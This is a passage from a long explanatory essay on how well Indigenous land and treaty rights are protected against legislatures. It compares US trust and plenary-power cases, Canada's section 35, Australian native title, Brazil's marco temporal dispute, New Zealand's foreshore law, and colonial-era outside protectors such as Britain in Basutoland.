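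The Pyramid Lake Paiute of Nevada lost water through a federal conflict of interest. In 1913 the United States sued to settle rights to the Truckee River, which feeds their lake, and represented both the tribe and a federal irrigation project upstream. The final decree of 1944 gave the reservation water for farming but none for the lake's fishery. In 1973 the government went back to court to ask for more water for the tribe, but in *Nevada v. United States* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the tribe was bound by the 1944 decree. A private lawyer who represented two rivals for the same water could expect to be disqualified or disbarred, but the Court excused the government because Congress had given it both jobs. Three days later, in *Mitchell II*, the Court held the government to a trustee's standard in managing the Quinault forest.

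The ruling had a practical justification, since thousands of farmers had relied on the decree for decades. But it made the tribe, which had not chosen its lawyer, suffer the consequences of the government's conflict of interest. President Nixon had pointed out the problem in 1970 and asked Congress to create an independent office to represent tribes in disputes over land and water, but Congress never did.

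The government is also an unusual trustee because it writes its own duties. A private trustee normally follows instructions from the person who set up the trust and cannot change them to suit himself. Congress, however, can rewrite the laws that govern Indian trust property, and the department writes the detailed regulations. After *Mitchell II*, each new rule that helped owners could also help them sue the government.

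### The duty in 2026

The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the Interior Department agency that does most of this work, defines the trust responsibility as a "legally enforceable fiduciary obligation" to protect tribal treaty rights, lands and resources. After the Navajo cases, only some of that obligation is legally enforceable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, the bureau's list of its recent achievements, is mostly practical. It describes a new electronic system for probate, the process of passing a dead person's property to the heirs. It also reports payments of more than $28 million to families after officials completed cases at Fort Berthold in North Dakota, and a record $66 million to Native families in May.

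Faster probate matters to heirs, who may wait years for money that is already theirs. However, a record payment partly reflects how much unpaid money had built up. It also measures only how quickly officials released the money, not whether they had earned a fair return on it. The bureau also counts drug seizures and a new Hopi jail among its achievements, so it sees its trust responsibility as extending well beyond property.

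In *Restoring Inaawendewin to the Trust Relationship*, Fletcher (2026) traces the trust duty to the treaties and calls it a "duty of protection" that the United States accepted and then largely ignored. *Inaawendewin* is an Anishinaabe principle of accountability within a relationship. Fletcher's example is the wild rice harvest of the western Great Lakes, in which many kernels fall back into the water and seed the next crop. He sees some signs of improvement, including places where the rice is thriving again.

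His account has support from Marshall. A year after comparing tribes to wards, Marshall wrote in *Worcester* that a weak nation does not give up self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. On this view, the United States owes a duty to the tribe as a government, and that duty gives federal officials no general power to decide for it. So broad a duty is hard to enforce in court, because judges can work out what a fair price for timber would have been much more easily than they can measure accountability between nations.

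### A beneficiary who cannot check

Marshall's description of the Quinault owners in *Mitchell II* raises the question of whether a legal duty can protect people who have no way of knowing when the trustee breaks it. If a department saves $1 million by neglecting a forest, and the owners lose $2 million but have a one-in-five chance of discovering and proving the neglect, the expected damages are only $400,000, less than the department saved. Care becomes cheaper than neglect only if that chance exceeds one in two. In practice the deterrent is even weaker, because the United States usually pays damages from a general Treasury fund rather than from the budget of the department at fault.

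Requiring the trustee to prove that it paid would help, since the trustee would then lose money if records were missing. But this works only for losses that show up in records. An account book can show that a payment is missing, but not that a better manager would have sold the timber for twice as much. The owners need their own expert to show that. The White Mountain Apache could send engineers to inspect the buildings at Fort Apache, which is a large part of why the duty owed to them was worth $12 million.

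Another solution is for the beneficiary to take over the trustee's work. Since 1975 tribes have been able to run many federal programmes themselves under contract. In 1994 the economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves compared 75 tribes with substantial forests and found that timber operations became more productive and got better prices as tribal workers replaced federal ones. Tribes that took over may already have been better organised, which would exaggerate the benefit, but they also had a direct interest in the price.

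Some beneficiaries can neither do the trustee's work nor judge it, so they need someone independent of the trustee to oversee it. In 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee to oversee reform of the Indian accounts, but placed the office inside the Interior Department, under the secretary. The first Special Trustee, Paul Homan, resigned in January 1999 after the secretary reorganised his office over his objections.

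## Legislative override and constitutional limits

Congress created the Special Trustee's office by statute, so it could weaken or abolish the office in the same way. Most of the protections described so far have this weakness. A court can enforce a title, a treaty or a trust duty only while the law behind it lasts, and in most settler states the legislature that could change that law answered to people who wanted the land. The security of a right therefore depends on who can change it and what they would lose by changing it.

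*Abrogation* means that one party to a treaty cancels a treaty right on its own. *Plenary power* is the American doctrine that Congress has very broad authority over Indian affairs, including the power to abrogate treaties. *Entrenchment* means putting a right in a law, usually a constitution, that an ordinary legislative majority cannot change.

| Right | Who can end it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
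| Treaty right, United States | Congress | An ordinary law with a clear purpose, and payment if the right counts as property |
| Aboriginal and treaty rights, Canada | Parliament and the provinces | An amendment backed by seven of the ten provinces, with half the population |
| Native title protected from an Australian state by the Racial Discrimination Act | Federal Parliament | An ordinary law |
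| Just terms for federal takings, Australia | Voters | A referendum majority nationally and in four of the six states |
| Indigenous land, Brazil | Congress | An amendment passed twice by three-fifths of each house |
| Māori customary rights, New Zealand | Parliament | An ordinary law |

### Kagama and Lone Wolf

In 1883 the US Supreme Court freed Crow Dog, a Lakota whom a territorial court had sentenced to death for killing the chief Spotted Tail. The two families had already settled the matter by Lakota custom, with money, horses and a blanket, and no federal law covered the crime. Congress responded in 1885 by letting federal courts try Indians for murder and six other serious crimes on reservations. The court upheld this law in *Kagama*. Government lawyers had defended it under Congress's power to regulate commerce with the tribes, but the justices thought a criminal code had little to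 do with trade, so they based the power on the tribes' weakness instead. Because this power did not come from the Constitution's text, it had no obvious limit there.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) extended the doctrine to treaty land. The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 had set aside a reservation in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa and Comanche, and the Apache joined them there. Article 12 made any later cession of the shared land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

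In October 1892, 456 men signed an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and sell the surplus, more than two million acres, for $2 million. The federal agent, to whom the agreement promised land, certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which put the signers at 81%. The tribes soon complained that the interpreters had deceived them, for instance by giving the price as $2.50 an acre when it was about $1. In 1899 the interior secretary checked a payment roll from early 1893 and found 725 men over eighteen, or 639 if the count began at twenty-one. The signers made up 63% of the first count, 87 short of the required number, and 71% of the second, 23 short. That October a council of 571 men asked Congress not to ratify the agreement.

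Congress ratified the Jerome Agreement with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache in June 1900, as section 6 of a bill whose title mentioned only the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho. Congress removed the agent's land from the agreement and added 480,000 acres of shared pasture, but did not ask the tribes to approve the new terms. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale. Settlers began moving in while his appeal was pending.

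All nine justices ruled against Lone Wolf. They reasoned that the consent clause could not bind Congress, because the tribes could then prevent it from acting in "a possible emergency" by refusing consent. Congress could override an Indian treaty by passing a conflicting law, as it could a treaty with a foreign country. The justices declined to consider the fraud or the missing signatures, because they regarded Congress's power as political and its decision as final. They presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property, and said that a tribe that disagreed could appeal to Congress.

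The court identified no emergency. Its comparison with foreign treaties was also weak, because a foreign country can retaliate with tariffs or an army, and by 1900 the Kiowa could not use either. The justices referred them to Congress, but most of them could not vote in congressional elections. In 1955, half a century after settlers took the land, the Indian Claims Commission found that the price paid for it had been too low and awarded the three tribes about $2 million more.

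### Termination

The doctrine also allowed Congress to end its relationship with a tribe. In August 1953 Congress resolved to do so as quickly as possible. The roughly 109 tribes and bands that it terminated over the next decade or so had some 11,500 members and at least 1.36 million acres. Termination ended their federal services and the protection of their land from sale and state tax. Supporters said they were freeing Indians from federal control, and some tribal members who disliked the Bureau of Indian Affairs agreed.

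The Menominee of Wisconsin had a large forest, a sawmill and more than $10 million in the federal Treasury. In 1953 they wanted to pay each member $1,500 from that money, and Senator Arthur Watkins told them they would first have to accept termination. A council of about 170 people, in a tribe of some 3,000, voted to accept the principle. After termination took effect in 1961, the reservation became the poorest county in the state. Its hospital closed, and the tribe's company sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money for taxes.

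President Nixon rejected termination in 1970, and in 1973 a campaign by Menominee activists, including Ada Deer, persuaded Congress to restore the tribe's federal recognition. Congress later restored many other tribes, but it restored recognition more readily than land. The Klamath of Oregon regained recognition in 1986, but not the reservation of more than 800,000 acres that they had lost through termination. Congress began and ended termination without a constitutional amendment, and it could resume the policy without one.

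### Saying it plainly

Congress can end a treaty right. Under the *clear-statement rule*, however, courts assume that the right survives a new law unless Congress clearly meant to end it.

In *Menominee Tribe v. United States* (1968), the tribe sought compensation because Wisconsin had applied its hunting and fishing laws to members after termination. The treaty of 1854 did not mention hunting or fishing, but it gave the Menominee their reservation as a home "to be held as Indian lands are held", which the Supreme Court read as including the right to do both. The termination act said that state laws would apply to the Menominee as they did to other citizens. Two dissenting justices thought this plainly covered game laws. The majority held that Congress would not have abolished a treaty right in such a "backhanded way", without mentioning it or any compensation. The Menominee were therefore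 owed no money, since they still had the right.

The rule does not require Congress to use particular words. Dwight Dion, a Yankton Sioux, shot bald eagles on his reservation and cited a treaty right to hunt in his defense. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1986. It reasoned that Congress had let Indians apply for permits to take eagles for religious purposes, which showed that it had considered their hunting and decided to restrict it.

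### The Black Hills award

The Lakota had the same kind of consent clause as the Kiowa. Their 1868 treaty required three-quarters of adult men to sign any cession. In 1876 Congress cut off their food rations until they gave up the Black Hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land by statute in February 1877.

The Sioux first got into court in 1923 and lost in 1942. In 1978 Congress passed a law that let them argue the case again. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for them by eight votes to one and abandoned *Lone Wolf*'s automatic presumption that Congress had acted in good faith. Under the ruling, if Congress makes a real effort to give a tribe the full value of its land, it is acting as a trustee who exchanges one kind of property for another. Otherwise, it has taken the land and must pay. The justices held that it was not a fair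 exchange to give rations to a people whom the government had deprived of their hunting grounds.

The Lakota were awarded roughly $105 million, which was about $17 million for the value of the Black Hills in 1877 plus 5% simple interest a year. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion. The Lakota refused the money because they had not agreed to sell and did not want to appear to accept the taking. It stayed in a federal account, where it has grown to well over $1 billion. In the 1980s, a bill to return the federal land in the Black Hills without affecting private owners failed in Congress.

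The ruling in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980) gave Congress a financial reason to respect recognised title, but a tribe cannot use it to keep land that Congress is willing to pay for. The ruling also depended on Congress, which passed the 1978 law that allowed the Sioux to return to court.

### A land swap in the defence bill

The 1900 act that opened the Kiowa reservation is still in dispute because of its main part, which concerned the Fort Hall reservation. The Shoshone-Bannock Tribes had ceded part of Fort Hall in 1898 for $600,000, but kept the right to cut timber, graze animals, hunt and fish on the ceded land for as long as it remained public. The act allowed the government to transfer that land to private owners "only" under the homestead, townsite, stone and timber, and mining laws.

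The agribusiness company J.R. Simplot has wanted just over 700 acres of this land since 1994. Its fertiliser plant near Pocatello produces phosphogypsum waste, and the company expects to run out of space to store it in 2031. The plant and its waste pile are part of a federal clean-up site and have contaminated land, water and air since the 1940s, according to a court filing by the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes (2026). In 2020 the federal Bureau of Land Management used a general land law of 1976 to trade the land to Simplot for about 826 acres that the company owned.

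A district judge held the land exchange unlawful in 2023, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in *Shoshone Bannock Tribes v. USDOI* (2025). Judge Friedland reasoned that a waste dump did not come under any of the listed laws. The 1976 law repealed many older land laws by name but not the 1900 restriction, and under the clear-statement rule any doubt favoured the tribes. Judge Bumatay, dissenting, objected that the majority had let the Congress of 1900 bind later ones. He also noted the bureau's view that the exchange would leave 113 more acres open to tribal hunting and grazing and support about 3,763 jobs. Friedland answered that Congress could change the restriction by an ordinary law, as it had several times before, but had not done so in 1976.

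The full court refused to rehear the case in April 2026, with six judges dissenting, and in July the government asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The exchange had already taken place in December 2020, and the courts have not yet decided whether to undo it.

Congress may make that question irrelevant by authorising the land swap. The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho's Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026) reports that a short section of a 1,562-page defence bill would do so. Donna Thompson, who chairs the tribes' governing council, wants the section removed and calls the treaty rights "a continuing legal commitment". Simplot's spokesman replied that food security is national security. Senator James Risch of Idaho wrote the section, and the House's version of the bill did not include it, according to *Congress Urged to Reject Idaho Toxic Waste Dump Land Exchange*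 (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the swap.

A law that names the land and approves the swap would probably satisfy the clear-statement rule, which is meant to make Congress take open responsibility for ending a treaty right. Congress can avoid that responsibility more easily in a large defence bill, because a senator who objects to one section has to get it removed or vote against the whole defence programme. The Shoshone-Bannock could lose these rights through a section of such a bill, as the Kiowa lost their land through a section of a bill about Fort Hall. The tribes might then claim compensation under *Sioux Nation*, but their case would be hard, since they kept these rights only while the land was public.

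### Canada's section 35

Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 "recognized and affirmed" the existing Aboriginal and treaty rights of Canada's Aboriginal peoples. The federal government and nine premiers had dropped the clause from the draft in November 1981. After Aboriginal protests they put it back, adding the word "existing" because some premiers insisted on it. Legislatures can override some other constitutional rights for five years at a time, but that power does not cover section 35 rights.

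The Supreme Court of Canada explained how the section works in *R. v. Sparrow* (1990). Ronald Sparrow belonged to the Musqueam, the people who won the golf course case. Officials charged him with fishing in the Fraser River with a net 45 fathoms long when the band's licence allowed 25. The court set out a test in stages:

1. Sparrow had to show an Aboriginal right to fish. The government could defeat it by proving that the Crown had clearly extinguished the right before 1982. Strict regulation did not count as extinguishment.
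2. He then had to show that the net limit interfered with the right, for example because it was unreasonable, caused undue hardship or stopped him from fishing in the way he preferred.
3. If he did, the government had to show a valid purpose for the limit. Conserving fish was one, but "the public interest" was too vague.
4. The government also had to show that it had respected its duty of loyalty to the Musqueam. This could include limiting the right no more than necessary, consulting them and paying compensation if it took property.

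In a fishery, the last stage of the test gives Aboriginal people priority. If conservation leaves 10,000 salmon to catch and the Musqueam need 10,000 for food, commercial and sport fishers get none. The court found that Sparrow had an existing right and ordered a new trial on whether the net limit interfered with that right and, if so, whether the government could justify the limit.

Section 35 requires a government to justify its limits on Aboriginal rights in court, whereas *Lone Wolf* required no justification. But in *Delgamuukw* (1997), the court broadened the acceptable reasons. It said that farming, forestry, mining, hydroelectric power and the settlement of newcomers could all justify limiting Aboriginal title, provided that the government treated the holders fairly. Settlers usually wanted land for these purposes, so much of the protection now lies in consultation and compensation.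 Section 35 also covers only "existing" rights, which excludes any that the Crown had extinguished before 1982.

### Australia's two protections

Eddie Mabo and the other Meriam islanders who sued in 1982 nearly lost their case before any court had ruled on their evidence. In 1985 Queensland passed a law declaring that the Crown had taken the islands in 1879 free of all earlier rights. The law offered no compensation and, if valid, would have defeated the islanders' claim.

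In *Mabo v Queensland (No 1)* (1988), the High Court of Australia held by four votes to three that a Queensland law was invalid because it extinguished property rights that only Torres Strait Islanders could hold and left everyone else's intact. This conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act of 1975, which guaranteed people of every race equal enjoyment of the right to own and inherit property. Under the Australian constitution, federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The islanders' claim therefore survived, and they won it in *Mabo (No 2)*.

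One vote decided the case, and the protection came from an ordinary statute, the Racial Discrimination Act. The states cannot override the act, but the federal Parliament can suspend it. Parliament did so in 2007 for its emergency measures in the Northern Territory, which included compulsory five-year leases over dozens of Aboriginal communities. It restored the act there three years later.

The constitution also requires the federal government to provide "just terms" when it acquires property. In *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2025), the High Court applied this rule to native title. The Gumatj clan, led by Galarrwuy Yunupingu until his death in 2023, sought compensation for bauxite mining on the Gove Peninsula, in the far north. The federal government had governed the Northern Territory from 1911 to 1978 and had granted mining leases there. It argued that the Crown had always been able to extinguish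 native title, so ending it took no one's property. A similar argument defeated the Tee-Hit-Ton in 1955. A majority of the High Court rejected the government's argument, which opened the way to compensation for federal acts long before 1975. The clan has sought up to A$700 million, but the ruling did not set the amount.

Australia's just-terms rule does not bind the states, and it allows the federal government to take land if it pays for it. Voters are unlikely to repeal the rule, since they have approved only eight of 45 proposed constitutional amendments. New protections are hard to add for the same reason. In 2023 about 60% of voters rejected an amendment to create an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice.

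### Brazil's cut-off date

Article 231 of Brazil's 1988 constitution protects possession more directly than the just-terms rule does. It recognises Indigenous peoples' "original" rights to the lands they traditionally occupy, makes those lands inalienable and cancels private titles to them. But it does not specify when a people must have occupied the land. Farmers and their allies in Congress argued for a cut-off date, the *marco temporal*, under which a people could claim only land it held, or was already fighting for in court, on 5 October 1988, when the constitution took effect.

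The 1988 cutoff date would give farmers certainty, and many of them hold titles that a state government sold to their families decades ago. But it would also reward anyone who had driven an Indigenous people off their land before then. Until 1988, Brazilian law treated many Indigenous people as wards of the state, so they could rarely have brought the lawsuit that the rule required.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court rejected the cut-off date in September 2023 by nine votes to two. Within a week, the Senate passed a bill imposing it. President Lula vetoed much of the bill, and Congress overrode most of the vetoes that December. Two years later, the court struck down the date again. Crítica's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026) reports that Indigenous-rights groups still object to other parts of the ruling, including weaker consultation and the payment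 of compensation to invaders who built on the land in "good faith".

The appeals mostly concern such conditions, including whether compensation should cover the bare land as well as buildings and whether occupants may stay during the process (Correio do Povo, *STF retoma nesta sexta julgamento de recursos sobre Lei do Marco Temporal*). If the government must pay before farmers leave, a shortage of money can delay a people's return as effectively as a cut-off date. Gilmar Mendes, the justice in charge of the case, voted in June 2026 to keep the whole ruling (Richter, 2026, *Mendes vota para manter íntegra da invalidação do marco temporal*). By August the court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed with him on seven points. *STF retoma julgamento de recursos do marco temporal* (Abrão, 2026) lists new demarcations, compensation and occupation among the subjects in dispute. On 14 August a justice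 asked for more time, which suspended the vote (Brasil de Fato, 2026, *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal*).

Congress can also try to amend the constitution. In December 2025 the Senate approved an amendment containing the cut-off date by 52 votes, three more than it needed. The amendment then had to pass the lower house. Even if it did, the court could strike it down, because Brazil's constitution forbids amendments that abolish individual rights, and the court might count Indigenous land rights among them. Entrenching these rights in the constitution has so far stopped Congress from imposing the date by ordinary law, but it offers less protection when one interest can assemble three-fifths of the legislature.

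### New Zealand's foreshore

New Zealand's Parliament faces no such obstacle. In June 2003 the Court of Appeal held unanimously in *Ngati Apa v Attorney-General* that Māori groups could ask the Māori Land Court whether they still owned parts of the foreshore and seabed under customary law. The Court of Appeal did not decide that they owned any. Many New Zealanders feared losing access to beaches, and within days the government announced that it would legislate.

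New Zealand's parliament passed the Foreshore and Seabed Act of 2004 by 66 votes to 54, after a protest march of 15,000 or more people. The Act gave the Crown ownership of the public foreshore and seabed and ended claims to customary ownership there, but it did not affect about 12,500 private properties. Ministers could have guaranteed access to beaches without ending the claims. A UN committee on racial discrimination criticised the law, and the minister Tariana Turia resigned to help found the Māori Party.

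That party later supported a different government, which repealed the act in 2011. Under the replacement, groups that had used an area exclusively since 1840 without substantial interruption could win a limited customary title, which did not let them sell the land or exclude the public. In 2023 the Court of Appeal interpreted this test generously. The government drafted a bill to tighten the test, and went ahead even after the Supreme Court overturned much of that interpretation in December 2024. Parliament passed the bill in October 2025 and applied the stricter test to cases decided since July 2024.

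British Columbia disliked the *Cowichan* ruling at least as much, but section 35 prevented it from cancelling Aboriginal title by statute, so it appealed.

### The democratic objection

Entrenchment lets voters from decades ago, or their representatives, limit what today's voters can do, and lets judges decide how far those limits go. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that citizens who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require, and that elected legislators should settle such disagreements because voting gives each citizen an equal say. Voters could not remove the judges in *Sparrow* and *Delgamuukw*, though those judges had to weigh fish stocks, jobs and a people's claims, as legislators do.

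Waldron's argument assumes a working democracy in which most people care about minority rights, and he accepts that it may not hold otherwise. The United States did not meet that condition at the time of *Lone Wolf*. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Indians, or 0.3% of a population of 76 million, and most Indians could not vote. Even with full voting rights, they could not have defeated a majority that wanted their land. Also, when a legislature elected by one party to a treaty cancels it, the other party has not had an equal say.

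This reply justifies protection against the majority, but it does not show that judges should provide it, because the weaker population could hold a veto itself. Fiji's 1970 constitution created such a veto by requiring six of the eight senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs to consent to any change in the main Fijian land laws. A veto like this can be unfair to others. Tenants of Indian descent, whose community made up about half the population, could not reform those laws without the chiefs' agreement. Article 12 of the Medicine Lodge treaty had given Kiowa and Comanche men a similar veto, but Congress could override it by ordinary law. Fiji's veto had constitutional force and lasted until 1987, when an army made up almost entirely of indigenous Fijians overthrew the government and the army's leader abolished the constitution. Later constitutions kept the ban on selling Fijian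 land.

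## Rival powers, distant governments and votes

Fiji's ban on land sales survived the coup of 1987 because the indigenous Fijians who led the coup wanted to keep it. In most other cases the soldiers belonged to the stronger side, so a weaker population needed another way to make a government honour its rights. Some peoples could threaten to join a rival empire. Others appealed to a distant government that, unlike the settlers, did not want their land, and some later used their own votes, money and organisation. These methods can make a legal right harder to break, though they are not legal rights themselves.

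An *outside protector* is a power, such as a rival empire or a distant government, that is able and willing to restrain a neighbour who wants a weaker population's land. Its protection ends when it leaves, loses interest, wants the land for itself, or gives up the weaker population in exchange for something it values more.

### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

In the summer of 1701 the Haudenosaunee, whose country lay between New York and French Canada, made peace with France and its Native allies at Montreal. At Albany they also signed over western hunting grounds to the English king, hoping he would defend their claim to the land. For the next half-century they mostly stayed out of the two empires' wars, while trading with both and accepting their gifts. Either empire stood to lose a great deal if they joined the other. In 1753 the Mohawk leader Hendrick, angry about land frauds,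 told New York's governor that the alliance with Britain was over. The British government was expecting another war with France and told the colonies to hold a conference with the Haudenosaunee, which they did the next year.

This leverage lasted only as long as two empires were competing for Haudenosaunee support. Once Britain had driven the French from Canada, General Jeffery Amherst cut back on gifts and gunpowder because he no longer had to compete with the French for allies. In 1763, the year France formally ceded Canada, nations around the Great Lakes, including some Seneca, attacked the British forts and captured eight. The attacks hastened the Royal Proclamation that reserved the western lands for Indians, so force briefly gave these nations the kind of leverage they had lost when the French left.

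In 1783 Britain gave the United States the land south of the Great Lakes in a treaty that did not mention its Native allies. But Britain kept several forts there until 1796, and American leaders feared that the Haudenosaunee would join the nations fighting them in the Ohio country. George Washington sent Timothy Pickering to prevent this. In the Treaty of Canandaigua of November 1794, the United States acknowledged the Haudenosaunee's remaining lands and returned some land it had taken from the Seneca ten years earlier. The Ohio nations had already lost their main battle that August. When their warriors retreated to a nearby British fort, its commander shut the gates because Britain did not want another war with the United States.

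Britain tried once more to protect its Native allies, partly to defend Canada. At peace talks in Ghent in August 1814, its negotiators demanded a permanent Indian territory between Canada and the United States, an idea British officials had first considered in 1755. The Americans refused, and Britain, exhausted by two decades of war with France, dropped the demand that autumn. It accepted a clause that restored to the tribes the rights and possessions they had held in 1811. Despite the clause, the United States kept about 23 million acres that Andrew Jackson had just taken from the Creeks, and Britain did nothing about it.

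No European power seriously backed the eastern tribes after that, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The timing fits the view that rivalry between the powers had protected the tribes. But the American population also more than tripled between 1790 and 1830, so the tribes would have grown weaker relative to the United States even if Britain had kept backing them.

### The Mapuche frontier

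The Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence for far longer, mainly by fighting for it. In a revolt that began in 1598, they destroyed Spain's towns south of the Bío Bío River. At Quilín in 1641, Spain recognised their autonomy, and they promised to side with it against foreign enemies. Spain needed its soldiers to fight a revolt in Catalonia and feared the Dutch, who occupied the ruined port of Valdivia two years later. The Dutch soon left, partly because the local people stopped supplying them with food.

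The terms of later agreements between the Spanish and the Mapuche mostly depended on the latest fighting. In 1651 the Spanish obtained terms that banned the Mapuche from carrying weapons without permission and made them help build forts. A huge uprising four years later ended those terms. In the 1760s a governor tried to settle the Mapuche in towns, but another uprising ended the plan. When Spain defeated the Huilliche, a southern Mapuche people, in 1793, the peace terms opened part of their land to settlers. The treaties did help both sides manage trade and settle disputes.

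Chile made its own treaty with Mapuche leaders in 1825, then conquered their territory between 1861 and 1883. Rising demand for wheat had made the land more valuable, and railways, telegraphs and repeating rifles had made it easier to take. Argentina was conquering the Mapuche and their allies across the Andes, which closed off refuge there. Chile left the Mapuche about 500,000 hectares, roughly a twentieth of their former territory.

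A French lawyer, Orélie-Antoine de Tounens, had also made the Mapuche's position worse by declaring himself king of Araucanía in 1860, with the support of some Mapuche leaders. The French government did not back him, but Chilean politicians cited the danger of a foreign foothold as a reason to occupy the region. A rival may deter an attack if it is strong enough to punish one, but otherwise its presence may give the stronger side a reason to attack sooner.

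### Basutoland

Moshoeshoe built the Basotho kingdom in the 1820s, partly from refugees of regional wars, and ruled it from the mountain of Thaba Bosiu. Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent, began arriving from the Cape in the 1830s. In an 1858 letter, reproduced by Fordham University, Moshoeshoe recalled that they had asked his permission to live on his borders and later claimed the land he had lent them. A British governor had marked out his territory by treaty in 1843. The next governor found it "difficult to take them away", though he did not tell Moshoeshoe that the Boers had any right to stay.

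Britain withdrew from the area in 1854 and left the Boers their own republic, the Orange Free State. The Boers could buy modern rifles, while the Basotho relied largely on old guns and poor, often home-made powder. By 1866 the Free State had forced Moshoeshoe to sign away most of his farmland, and when fighting resumed the Boers destroyed crops to starve his people. He kept appealing to Britain. Cambridge University Library's *Letters from Moshoeshoe seeking British protection, 1867* notes that a European adviser may have written some of these appeals for him.

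London agreed largely because it expected the intervention to be cheap. According to a history podcast on iono.fm, the junior minister for the colonies, C. B. Adderley, supported it on condition that it cost nothing. Philip Wodehouse, the governor at the Cape, annexed Basutoland on 12 March 1868. The following year Britain settled the border with the Free State. The Boers kept the good farmland west of the Caledon River, which left Basutoland with about half its former territory.

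In 1871 Britain handed Basutoland to the Cape Colony without consulting the Basotho. The Cape soon had its own elected government, and the Basotho could take part in its politics only by giving up their laws and customs. In 1880 the Cape's prime minister, Gordon Sprigg, ordered the Basotho to hand over their guns and announced that he would open their southern district to white settlers. Almost half of Basotho men owned a gun, and many had worked in the diamond mines to buy one. The Basotho sent a delegation to the Cape Parliament, which refused to hear it.

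The Basotho then fought the Cape in the Gun War. They had about 23,000 men against the Cape's 4,000, and other peoples revolted at the same time. London refused to send troops because a self-governing colony was supposed to pay for its own security. The war had cost the Cape £3 million by January 1881, and in April it accepted a settlement that let the Basotho keep their southern district and, for a yearly fee, their guns. The Cape could not enforce even these terms. In 1884 Britain took Basutoland back under direct rule, leaving the chiefs most of their authority and keeping settlers off the land.

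### Keeping Basutoland out of South Africa

Four British colonies, two of them former Boer republics, united as South Africa in 1910. Their politicians wanted Basutoland included, and historians disagree about why London refused. *The African Role in the Failure of South African Colonialism, 1902-1910* (Mekenye, 2000) credits African opposition and the fear of another war. When Paramount Chief Letsie II asked in May 1908 what union would mean for his people, a Colonial Office official called Basutoland "a very prickly hedgehog" and recalled the Gun War. A delegation of chiefs met the king in London the following February. Meanwhile, rumours spread that Letsie's brother was raising money for guns, and British officers planned for a guerrilla war in the mountains.

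Hyam (1970) argues in *African Interests and the South Africa Act, 1908–1910* that the imperial government was decisive, rather than local African and missionary pressure. *Britain, South Africa, and the High Commission Territories* (1998) agrees that London made the decision, but adds that every statesman involved expected the territories to be transferred to South Africa eventually.

These accounts are partly compatible, since London could have made the decision because it feared a revolt. But Britain also kept Bechuanaland and Swaziland out of the union, and neither had beaten a colony in a war. In 1909, African leaders from inside the four colonies sent petitions and a delegation to London to ask for the vote, but they failed. Protest seems to have worked better where London still governed, because London could protect people there by leaving things as they were.

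The law that created South Africa set conditions for any later transfer of the territories. According to Hyam, these included a ban on selling African land and the survival of the Basotho national council. The legal treatise *Responsible government in the Dominions* predicted that these terms would protect the territories at least as well as any that Britain could negotiate later. They would probably not have lasted, and Basutoland was much safer outside South Africa than it would have been inside with these guarantees. The same law required a two-thirds majority to remove the voting rights of Coloured (mixed-race) men in the Cape. In the 1950s the South African government enlarged the Senate to get that majority, then removed those rights.

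South Africa repeatedly asked Britain for the territories, the last time in July 1956, according to Hansard (1961). Britain replied that it had pledged to consult the inhabitants and let its own Parliament express a view first. In Hyam's view, ministers refused after 1924 mainly because they feared and disliked Afrikaner nationalism, according to Rich's *British imperial policy, trusteeship and the appeasement of white South African power*. Britain's reasons had therefore changed since 1868, though they still favoured the Basotho. Basutoland became independent as Lesotho in 1966.

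British protection also had drawbacks. *British Policy Towards the High Commission Territories* discusses a common charge that Britain neglected all three territories, partly because its governments considered their future uncertain while South Africa kept claiming them. The Basotho never recovered their best farmland, and many had to work in South African mines. Britain also did not protect Lesotho after independence. In 1986 South Africa closed the border almost completely, which helped bring about a military coup, but Lesotho kept its land and its independence.

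### Three chiefs in London

In 1895 Britain was about to hand the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to the British South Africa Company, a business run by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes with a royal charter to govern territory. Three chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, sailed to England to object. Parsons's *Khama and Jameson* recounts that Joseph Chamberlain, the new colonial secretary, listened to them and then left on a six-week holiday. Meanwhile the chiefs toured Britain, speaking in chapels and at civic receptions. They said the company would take their land and fill the country with liquor shops. When reporters asked Khama whether Rhodes's assurances satisfied him, he answered that "the words would be worth nothing if they are not placed on record".

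Rhodes complained of losing to "three canting natives". Parsons thinks that Chamberlain made concessions partly to win back Protestant voters outside the Church of England, many of whom attended those chapels. *Three men on a mission* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of Parsons's book on the visit, credits the chiefs' limited success to newspaper coverage.

In November Chamberlain let the three chiefs keep large reserves under the Crown, but they had to give up a strip of land for a railway, and the company could still expect to get the rest of the protectorate. Mmegi's *Back 4d future* reports that they also had to let company troops cross their territories. At the end of December those troops invaded the Transvaal, a Boer republic, from the border strip. The invasion, the Jameson Raid, failed and disgraced Rhodes, and Britain abandoned the plan to give him the protectorate. The chiefs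 were partly lucky, but if they had stayed at home, the company might already have controlled the whole territory before the raid.

Appeals to London often failed. In 1889 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, sent two envoys to Queen Victoria. Britain granted Rhodes's company its charter later that year, and the company conquered the Ndebele in 1893 with the help of troops Khama sent. Protection that depends on public sympathy favours people the public already likes, and chapel audiences found Khama easy to support because he was a Christian who had banned alcohol.

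### When the centre takes the land

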